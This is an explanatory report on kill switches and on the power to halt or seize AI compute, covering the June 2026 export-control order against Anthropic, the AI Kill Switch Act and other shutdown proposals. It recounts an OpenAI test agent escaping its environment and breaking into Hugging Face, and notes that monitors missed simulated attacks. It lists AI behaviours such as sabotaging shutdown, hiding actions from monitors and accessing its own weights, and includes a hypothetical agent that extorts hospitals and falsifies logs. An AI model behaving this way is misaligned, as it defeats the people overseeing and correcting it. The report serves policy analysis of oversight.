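# The power to halt or seize AI compute as a means of disarming rivals

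## How a power to stop a rogue AI becomes a power over rivals

The power to halt or seize AI compute is the ability to stop or take control of the machines that run AI systems. Governments, chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers each hold some part of it. Many proposals to expand it come from people who fear that an AI system will escape its operators and want a way to shut it down. The same means would work against a competing company or a hostile state, because these rivals depend on the same kind of machines. Interest in the subject grew sharply in the summer of 2026. In June the US government forced one developer to withdraw its two strongest models, and in July another developer's test agents broke into an outside company.

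### What AI runs on, and what it means to stop it

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. *Compute* means the chips on which developers train and run AI systems, along with the power and networks those chips need. An *AI chip* is a processor for AI work, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, linked in a large data center. A company without its own data center can rent computing capacity from a *cloud* provider.

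Training produces the *model weights*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these as the billions of numbers that make up a model; anyone with the weights and enough compute can run a copy. Running a trained model is called *inference*. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers and get answers back, so the developer can cut them off at any time.

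Chips are easier to control than a model's weights, which can be copied like any other file. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base much of their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Users can be physically kept away from hardware, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to restrict. A small number of firms also dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips. So anyone who wants to stop an AI system but doesn't control its weights will tend to go after its compute.

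A *rogue AI* is an AI system acting outside its operators' control in ways they cannot readily correct. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, writes that such incidents could take many forms and vary widely in severity. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". In a real incident in July 2026, reported by the German broadcaster DW, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers) left the environment where OpenAI was testing it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

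To *halt* compute or a model is to stop it from working while its owner keeps it. To *seize* compute or weights is to take control of them, so that the taker can use them. To *disarm* a rival is to remove its ability to develop or use advanced AI, temporarily or permanently. Halting and seizing are ways to disarm a rival. Keeping most of a country's AI chips off for a year would disarm it for at least that year, but cutting a data center's power for an afternoon would only halt the data center.

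### Who controls which switch

No single button can shut down a powerful AI system, because such systems run across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Press coverage still tends to speak of "the" AI kill switch. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead sorts the possible switches into levels of intervention, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to networks and software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. The action at each level can be targeted or broad.

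The table below uses those levels. The holders in the last column are examples, based partly on the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues, Vermeer and Axios describe.

| Level | A narrow action | A broad action | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Let one chip's operating license lapse (proposed) | Let the licenses of a whole class of chips lapse (proposed) | The regulator that renews the license, or the chip maker that administers it |
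| Infrastructure | Disconnect one chip | Cut the power to a data center | The data center's operator, the cloud provider, the electricity supplier |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many networks from one another | Internet providers and the companies that run the internet's backbone |
| Software | Halt one request or one agent | Suspend a customer's whole account, or withdraw a model | The model's developer, or the business running the agent |

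An *operating license* here means a signed, expiring permission; a chip stops or slows down if it doesn't have one. Nobody has yet put such a scheme into general use.

The intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out. Under the licensing proposal, for instance, one company would own the chip, another would administer its license, and a regulator would decide on renewal. A government that can give orders to the intervention owner also controls the intervention indirectly, within the limits of what the law allows and the courts will enforce. For example, twelve organizations run the root servers of the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and by Vermeer's count nine of them have their headquarters in the United States and so come under its government's authority.

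### What containment demands

Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's servers and is running elsewhere. A power able to stop it would need four properties.

A power to stop a rogue AI would have to reach compute that its holder does not own. In July, OpenAI could switch off its own machines but not those belonging to Hugging Face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of RAND exercises in which the same difficulty arose. In four sessions, current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. They faced a simulated cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. All four groups wanted to shut the infected systems down, but they noted that private companies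 had built and deployed those systems, that many of the robots might come from abroad, and that the government's ability to switch any of them off was poor.

It would also have to act quickly. Vermeer picked the measures in his paper partly because the United States might carry them out alone and at short notice. Developers have also moved toward faster shutdowns of their own systems. Axios reports that since the July incident, OpenAI's responders must pause an agent flagged by its monitoring unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

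The operator of a data center may not want to shut it down. Doing so stops the work of everyone using it and exposes the operator to angry customers and perhaps lawsuits. Vermeer told USA TODAY that if operators are not liable for failing to use a kill switch, it might not be rational for them ever to use it. He made a similar point to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article, adding that an operator would be at a competitive disadvantage if it shut down while others kept running. A switch that needs the operator's consent may therefore go unused in the emergency it was built for. This has led to demands that someone else be able to order the shutdown, and one of the 2026 bills in Congress takes up that demand.

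The last property, an uncomfortable one, is that the power must be usable while people still disagree about the facts. The RAND players did not know at first who had attacked. They wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan if the attack was an act of war by China, but to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks if it came from a rogue AI, and they could not do both. Detection inside the companies is patchy as well. According to Axios, automated monitors in Anthropic's trials missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Vermeer told USA TODAY that one would want to pull a kill switch quickly and also "know pretty well" that it was necessary. Doing both is difficult because proof takes time, and a system that copies itself can keep spreading in the meantime. The RAND players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was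 to blame. One was to isolate data centers that might be compromised, which means halting them on suspicion.

### Why the same properties serve a coercer

The four properties described above also suit someone who wants to weaken a competitor or force a concession from it. The competitor or its cloud provider owns the compute, so the coercer needs a power that reaches beyond its own property. The coercer must act before the target can move its work elsewhere or get a court order. The target will certainly not consent, so the power has to work without its consent. And a coercer with a weak accusation does best with a power that nobody has to justify in advance.

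A chip that needs a license to run stops in the same way when the license lapses, whether the regulator feared a rogue system or resented a foreign laboratory. Sastry and colleagues broadly favor governing AI through compute, but they warn that hardware which regulators can disable remotely brings "potential for the abuse of power", and they call compute governance as a whole a double-edged sword.

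Outsiders also cannot tell the motive from the act alone. One of the extreme measures Vermeer examines is detonating nuclear weapons in space to burn out electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. He writes that without prior communication and credible signals of intent, other nuclear states would see something that looks exactly like a preemptive strike. The June order against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was far less extreme but also ambiguous, because the letter fits both sides' accounts. The government's side described a grave hole in a model's safeguards that the company had declined to fix, while Anthropic described minor flaws that other public models shared. Rozenshtein observes that on Anthropic's account, the order looks at best like an overreaction and at worst like another step in a campaign to punish the company.

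A kill switch can also matter when nobody uses it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum essay, recommends giving developers, board members and several political leaders remote access to kill switches, partly because this would spread negotiating leverage among them. That may be a benefit, as the essay claims, but its reasoning treats access to a shutdown as bargaining power.

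In political science, *compellence* means using a threat to make someone act or stop acting. For example, a government might tell a foreign developer to abandon a training run or lose its cloud access.

*Deterrence* uses a threat to keep someone from starting. The same government might announce that the developer will lose its access if it starts a training run above a certain size. If the developer never starts such a run, the threat may have worked, or the developer may never have planned one.

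A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one side takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A state might put remote switches into the chips it exports only because it fears rogue AI. The buyers would still be exposed to a shutdown they could not prevent, which would give them a reason to make their own chips. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the things that could make compute governance fail.

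### Containing takes every copy, coercing takes one target

The same power to halt or seize compute can be used to contain a rogue AI or coerce a rival, but coercion is easier because it only has to hurt one chosen target. Containment has to reach every copy of the AI, since one surviving copy of the weights, with enough compute, can start the problem again.

A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. Say that a switch stops any one copy with probability *p*, that *n* copies are running in different places, and that success in one place is independent of success in another. The chance of stopping them all is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. A switch that works half the time has about one chance in a thousand against ten copies. Aimed at one rival's data center it has one chance in two, and for many purposes that is quite enough to make a threat worth listening to. (The independence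 is a simplification: copies in the same building go down together.)

Vermeer's analysis of an internet shutdown contains a real-world example of a containment measure that could be used against rivals. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, the buildings where networks hand traffic to one another, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. It would not stop a capable rogue AI, because traffic could still move over private links and satellites, and even a completely successful shutdown would contain the system without eradicating it. Yet the same plan might cut some regions of the world off entirely, which would be enough for a state that wanted to punish one of them.

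Software switches show the gap too. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the small program that gives the model its memory and instructions and connects it to the outside world. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if one becomes unavailable. Withdrawing a model from service would therefore not reliably stop such an agent, but it does hurt the people who depend on the model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic's two models went offline in June, every downstream customer lost access for 18 days. One of them, Legion LegalTech, told a court that the loss was eroding its viability as a business.

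The asymmetry has limits. It depends on there being many copies of an AI in many places. If the system sits in one known data center, a modest switch can contain it. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and that local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. The asymmetry also applies more to hurting a rival than to disarming one. Anyone trying to take away a rival's AI altogether must find most of its compute and deal with weights that the rival has backed up or moved abroad, which starts to resemble the problem of containing a rogue AI. A rival company or state can also respond by going to court, turning to other suppliers or retaliating.

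### Objections

Rasser's proposal contains a good reply to much of this, which is that a shutdown power can be narrow, graduated and reversible. Under it, a narrow weakness in a model's safeguards would lead to a patch and monitoring, a moderate risk of misuse to conditions on the model's release, and a serious risk to temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order. On the technical side, Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request or session and leave the rest running.

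Such limits would reduce the damage from a mistaken order, and time limits would keep a coercer from applying pressure indefinitely. But precision also makes a switch easier to use against a single company, because everyone else is spared. Reversibility helps a coercer too, since compellence works by promising to stop the harm once the target complies, and destroyed chips can't be returned. The restraint on a coercer in Rasser's scheme comes from the procedure around the switch, which requires an independently validated finding and a written decision, and ends the order if the government misses its deadlines.

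Skeptics can rightly object that most of the proposed switches for chips do not exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that data centers would still need. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that an AI kill switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". But operators can already cut the power to a data center, and in June a letter from the Commerce Department took two leading models offline within hours. The lack of the other switches mainly means that there is still time to decide who should hold them.

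The hardest objection to answer is that a developer's ability to stop its own models need not give it power over rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring covers their own agents on their own systems, and however good it becomes, it gives neither company any technical control over the other. If every developer could stop only its own models, the world would be fairly safe from the abuse described here but less safe from rogue AI, for the reasons above.

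Even so, there are ways around that limit. A developer that sells access to its models can cut off a customer that competes with it. An outsider can also persuade a government to make the developer use its own brake. Rasser writes that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary prompted the June shutdown. The competitor was reportedly Amazon, which, as Rozenshtein notes, is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, so it also had an interest in Anthropic's success. Rasser does not accuse Amazon of bad faith, but he objects that officials settled the matter in private, with no independent check on the claim. *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from R Street, a think tank critical of the order, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI laboratories whenever a vulnerability surfaces, "regardless of who makes the claim".

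## Government orders to switch off a developer's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped two leading AI models by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic. Anthropic then switched the models off itself, without the government touching any hardware. Members of Congress, the governor of California and Anthropic have since proposed competing rules for such orders. They disagree mainly about who should decide and how much the decision-maker should have to prove first.

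### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 runs with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a limited group, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using the model to find and exploit software flaws. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

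Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It switched off the models within about seven hours, since Fortune reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Commerce relied on *export controls*, the rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It forbade Anthropic to let any foreign national use the two models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

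Anthropic cut off all users, Americans included, although Commerce had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes the explanation that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could not separate the users it had to exclude from those it could still serve. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

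The warning seems to have come from Amazon. Anthropic said the government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, Amazon itself reportedly gave the report to the administration, and White House officials then worried about China's access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak mattered, but not that it existed. It said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that what it learned about the technique came separately from officials. It believed that the technique unlocked the hidden abilities in only one specific instance, and that the same technique would unlock similar abilities in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such control. If so, controlling Fable 5 alone did little to keep those abilities from people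 who would misuse them. But if Anthropic was wrong, it had given hundreds of millions of people a model whose most important safeguard did not work.

The order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is fighting in court. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its product was. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the administration and now criticizes it, wrote that he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme about national security. The timing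 makes it plausible that they were targeting Anthropic, but the reported worry about China would be enough to explain the order.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Officials were worried about what people might do with the models, neither of which had escaped. Anthropic controlled access to them, was subject to US law and complied the same evening, so the episode does not show that a government could contain an escaped model. A letter would not stop a rogue copy running on somebody else's machines.

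Against a company, though, the letter worked about as fast as any technical switch could have. Officials could send it at almost no cost, without a new statute, a judge or access to Anthropic's servers. The order was aimed at foreigners but also shut out domestic customers, and because it covered non-citizen staff, it affected the company's own use of its models. The damage could also have gone well beyond lost subscriptions, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn notes that the decision could put investors off.

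Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The best-developed attempt at such a statute is a US House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill partly as a remedy for what happened in June, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted the bill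 passed before the current Congress ended in early January.

The text covers only large commercial developers. The computing power used to develop the AI system must have been worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must operate that system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The tests don't depend on nationality, so the text could cover a foreign developer with enough revenue, though it might be hard to make that developer obey.

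The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would act through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 90 days of enactment, it would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. CISA's voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown would not be due until day 180, so a company might have to build these controls three months before the agency offers any guidance. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

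A covered incident is any of four things:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

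The bill's examples of lost control include a system that disregards instructions in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", loosens its own safety restrictions, subverts monitoring or gains unauthorized access to its own weights. These behaviors don't count if they occur during *red-teaming* (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing.

The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether such an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, whose agreement isn't required. The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which could mean suspending one account or shutting the model down. The actions listed in the bill concern a system in use and don't mention training, but the list is not exhaustive, so the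 bill doesn't clearly rule out an order to stop a training run. The bill doesn't give DHS direct access to a developer's servers, as Anadolu Agency points out in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company carries out the order, and officials check afterwards through audits, operating data or on-site inspections.

The company must also preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how the system has been running. It must notify users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. This is a power to halt, not to seize, because the Secretary may not take the weights and the company can use them to restart the model once the order ends. Preserving the weights and telemetry also gives investigators the evidence they need to find out what went wrong. But if the model itself is dangerous, preserving its weights means that it still exists and somebody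 could steal it.

Under the House bill, a company has 48 hours after receiving an order to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, but the model must stay off in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the petition counts as refused and the order stands. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order, and it doesn't have to wait for the Secretary's answer first. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, though it doesn't forbid the court to suspend the order while it considers the case. Rasser's proposal, by contrast, would end an order if the government missed a deadline.

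### Where the bill would expose a disfavored firm

The bill's definition of an incident gives the government the most discretion. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. A model meets the definition if it hides an action from a monitor, or if it pursues an unintended goal in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 is narrower. It counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical incident only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it does not make such an incident grounds for a shutdown.

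If several developers' models misbehaved in the same way in the same month, the Secretary could shut down one developer's models and leave the rest running. A court might later call that arbitrary, but by then the chosen firm would have lost its customers' trust. The reporting rule makes the problem worse because each company would give the Secretary a list of its own incidents, and an honest company's list could be longer than a secretive one's. The bill sets no limit on how old an incident may be when an order relies on it, though a very old one would be a weak basis because the response must fit the incident's "immediacy".

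The wording about sabotage is also odd. Anadolu takes it to mean an AI system that sabotages its own shutdown, which is surely the main intention, but the text does not specify who or what must do the interfering. A hostile official could argue that a company's employees interfered with an earlier order by stalling, and treat the stalling as a new incident.

The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by rule within 90 days and every year after that. The factors to weigh include the burden on small businesses, the national security importance of a firm's work, and any other factor "the Secretary determines relevant". A Secretary could lower the revenue threshold to target one company, but this would be clumsy because rules are public and a lower threshold would probably cover that company's peers too.

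The bill doesn't set a standard of proof or require a finding by anyone independent of the department. It also doesn't make orders expire or require the Secretary to lift them once the danger has passed. The lack of an expiry date is the most useful omission for a coercer, because a target can wait out an order that it knows will lapse in two weeks.

Some clauses restrain the Secretary. An incident must already have happened, so fear of what a model might do is not enough. The response must be proportionate, and for each order the Secretary must send Congress a report that names the company, the determination behind the order and the actions ordered. That would make it harder to settle a matter privately, as officials did in June. When DHS writes its rules on shutdown capability, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and graduated, milder steps, such as slowing the model or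 moving customers to an earlier version. Fines require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A minor or technical breach that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery doesn't count as a violation.

Because the bill requires that an incident has already occurred, its text fits neither of the summer's famous cases well, although Lieu's office says that it addresses both. In June the government's concern was a jailbreak, which people use to misuse a model. A jailbreak on its own is not obviously an unintended goal of the system, an act of concealment or a harm on the required scale. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside an evaluation, using a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such a case. The bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment, so one could reasonably argue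 that an agent is no longer in a structured test once it has left the test environment, but a company's lawyers would contest this. The mismatch may be due to timing, since the printed text is dated July 13, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

A larger gap is that the bill's restraints bind only DHS. The bill amends the Homeland Security Act and leaves export controls as they are. Even if it became law, Commerce could still send another letter like the one in June, with no proportionality test, report to Congress or five-day clock.

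### How hard the fine presses

A company that defies an emergency order faces a fine of up to $20 million for each day of defiance. The cap is the same for every company, so it is a smaller burden for larger ones. A firm with annual revenue of *R* dollars takes in *R*/365 a day, so the maximum daily fine equals 7.3 billion/*R* days of revenue. The table shows this figure for three firms, assuming all their revenue comes from the model in question.

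| Yearly revenue | Revenue per day | Daily fine compared with daily revenue | 60 days of fines compared with yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | about 15 times | 240% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | equal | 16% |
| $30 billion | $82 million | about a quarter | 4% |

The smallest firm covered by the bill cannot afford to defy an order while it argues that the order is unlawful. The Secretary might take seven days to reply, and defying the order for that long could cost the firm $140 million, more than a quarter of its yearly revenue. The firm has 60 days to go to court, and defying the order for all 60 could cost it $1.2 billion. Even the smaller fine for breaking the bill's other rules, up to $2 million a day, can exceed what the firm earns in a day.

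By contrast, a firm earning more than $7.3 billion a year would lose less money by refusing a complete shutdown order than by obeying it, if fines were the only penalty. A firm earning $30 billion, for example, would lose about $82 million a day by obeying and at most $20 million a day in fines by refusing. It would also face a lawsuit, since the Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for other relief. Customers might also leave a company that openly ran a model the government had declared out of control. Still, this is a strange result for an emergency law, because the fine is heaviest on the firms with the least reach and too small to compel those whose models run most widely.

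The $20 million is a maximum. In setting the fine, the Secretary must weigh the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability, record and good faith, and whether it disclosed the problem itself. The company's size is not a listed factor, but the Secretary may also consider anything else "that justice may require". A lenient Secretary could therefore reduce the fine for a small firm, but a hostile one could leave it at the maximum.

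### Who would hold the switch under other rules

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 16, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would spread to search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks instead. The bill would give officials no new power to use against a company they dislike. Its weakness, which Vermeer identified, is that a company that loses money by shutting down a model may not do so in time.

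In October Politico obtained a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model.

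The draft's damage threshold is ten times that of the House bill, but it applies to harm that has not happened yet, so a judge could stop a model before anyone was hurt. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on that scale. A bigger worry is how long an order would take. Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Commerce would then have to reach its own view and persuade a judge. That would be reasonable for a dispute over a jailbreak, but it looks slow for a system that is copying itself.

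The clause that matters most to a company in Anthropic's position bars every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. If courts read "suspending" broadly enough to include an export control with the same effect, a letter like the June one would become unlawful. The draft thus closes the other routes to suspending a model, which the House bill leaves open. Anthropic wrote the draft and would be subject to it, and reactions to its terms have been mixed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that The News describes as giving the government authority to halt dangerous deployments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, rejected its terms outright in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also published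 a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said that the text was a discussion draft and agreed that parts of it could be improved.

California has gone furthest toward giving a state government the power to switch off models. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, told state agencies to recommend changes to state law by November 16, including a required kill switch for frontier models that an independent body would keep checking. The order itself created no power to shut anything down, though it is often mentioned as if it did. Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a similar requirement two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

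The recommendations went further than the order had. They would let state officials halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report. The developer could challenge the halt and ask a court to block it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the halt once the imminent danger had passed. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

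On paper this is a more careful design than the House bill, because it requires evidence of a stated strength and specifies when officials must stop. But much depends on what a "serious risk" of losing control means. Bureau of AI, in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, raises this problem with both California's plan and the outline of a federal SAFE AI Act that three House members released on November 19. Under either plan, whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure what counts as a serious risk.

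Another recommendation would have California cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Unlike an order to shut down an existing model, a cap would limit how fast a company could build its next one. It would therefore come closer to disarming a developer than a temporary halt does, especially if competitors in other countries faced no cap. None of the recommendations is binding until the legislature acts.

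The European Commission can already request, under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, where the Commission considers this "necessary and appropriate". It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be $900 million for the firm with $30 billion in revenue and about $15 million for the one with $500 million. Because the power covers only the European market, a developer could go on training the model and serving it elsewhere. Developers can usually identify a customer's country more easily than their nationality, so a European order would be less likely to become a worldwide one by accident,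 but it would also be less useful against a model that had escaped.

| Power or proposal | Who decides | What must hold first | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control, as in June | Commerce Department | A national security concern | Existing law, used once against particular models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
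| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgment | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A draft shown to lawmakers |
| California's recommendations | State officials, with court review afterwards | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | Needs state legislation |
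| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Existing law |

Several of these proposals could be in force at once. Lieu wants federal rules to leave room for stricter state ones, and Cimino has said that states should keep a role in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down its models. A developer in San Francisco might then answer to a Secretary in Washington, an official in Sacramento and the Commission in Brussels. Each could stop its model in some territory, and no other could lift that order. Every added official raises the chance of a mistaken or hostile order. Requiring several of them to agree before an order took effect would reduce that chance, but none of the proposals does so. Anthropic's draft comes closest, since both the department and the judge would have to be convinced.

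## Cutting off or taking over a data center

An order to a developer works only if the developer is able and willing to obey. Otherwise officials have to go to the building where the model runs and stop the machines or take them over. In the United States, stopping them by force is slow and legally uncertain. Taking them over is harder still, but officials could then use the machines themselves.

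### The Brown ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six escalating steps. Cutting the electricity is the last step because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the business using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
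| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the site's operator | Many private parties must block every path, under legal powers that are unsuitable or untested |
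| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches compute outside US jurisdiction |

The last rung matters only when the others have failed. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to. The system may have turned its operators' credentials and monitoring against them. People may also fail to agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so they may coincide for reasons other than chance.

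In one example of a moderately dangerous system, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a *colocation* data center, where several companies rent space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, while sending the firm falsified logs. The original developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware. Cutting the power could help here because the machines are in a known place. It probably wouldn't help against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

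A rival company is an easier target in one respect, since its main data centers have known addresses. Rungs 3 and 4 would fail because the owner would refuse, but officials could go straight to the network or the grid. However, Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Closing a rival's largest site might stop it from training its next model while it continued to sell the current one from elsewhere.

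### What happens when the grid connection goes

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. For backup power, they cite two recent events in which data centers kept running after losing their grid connection.

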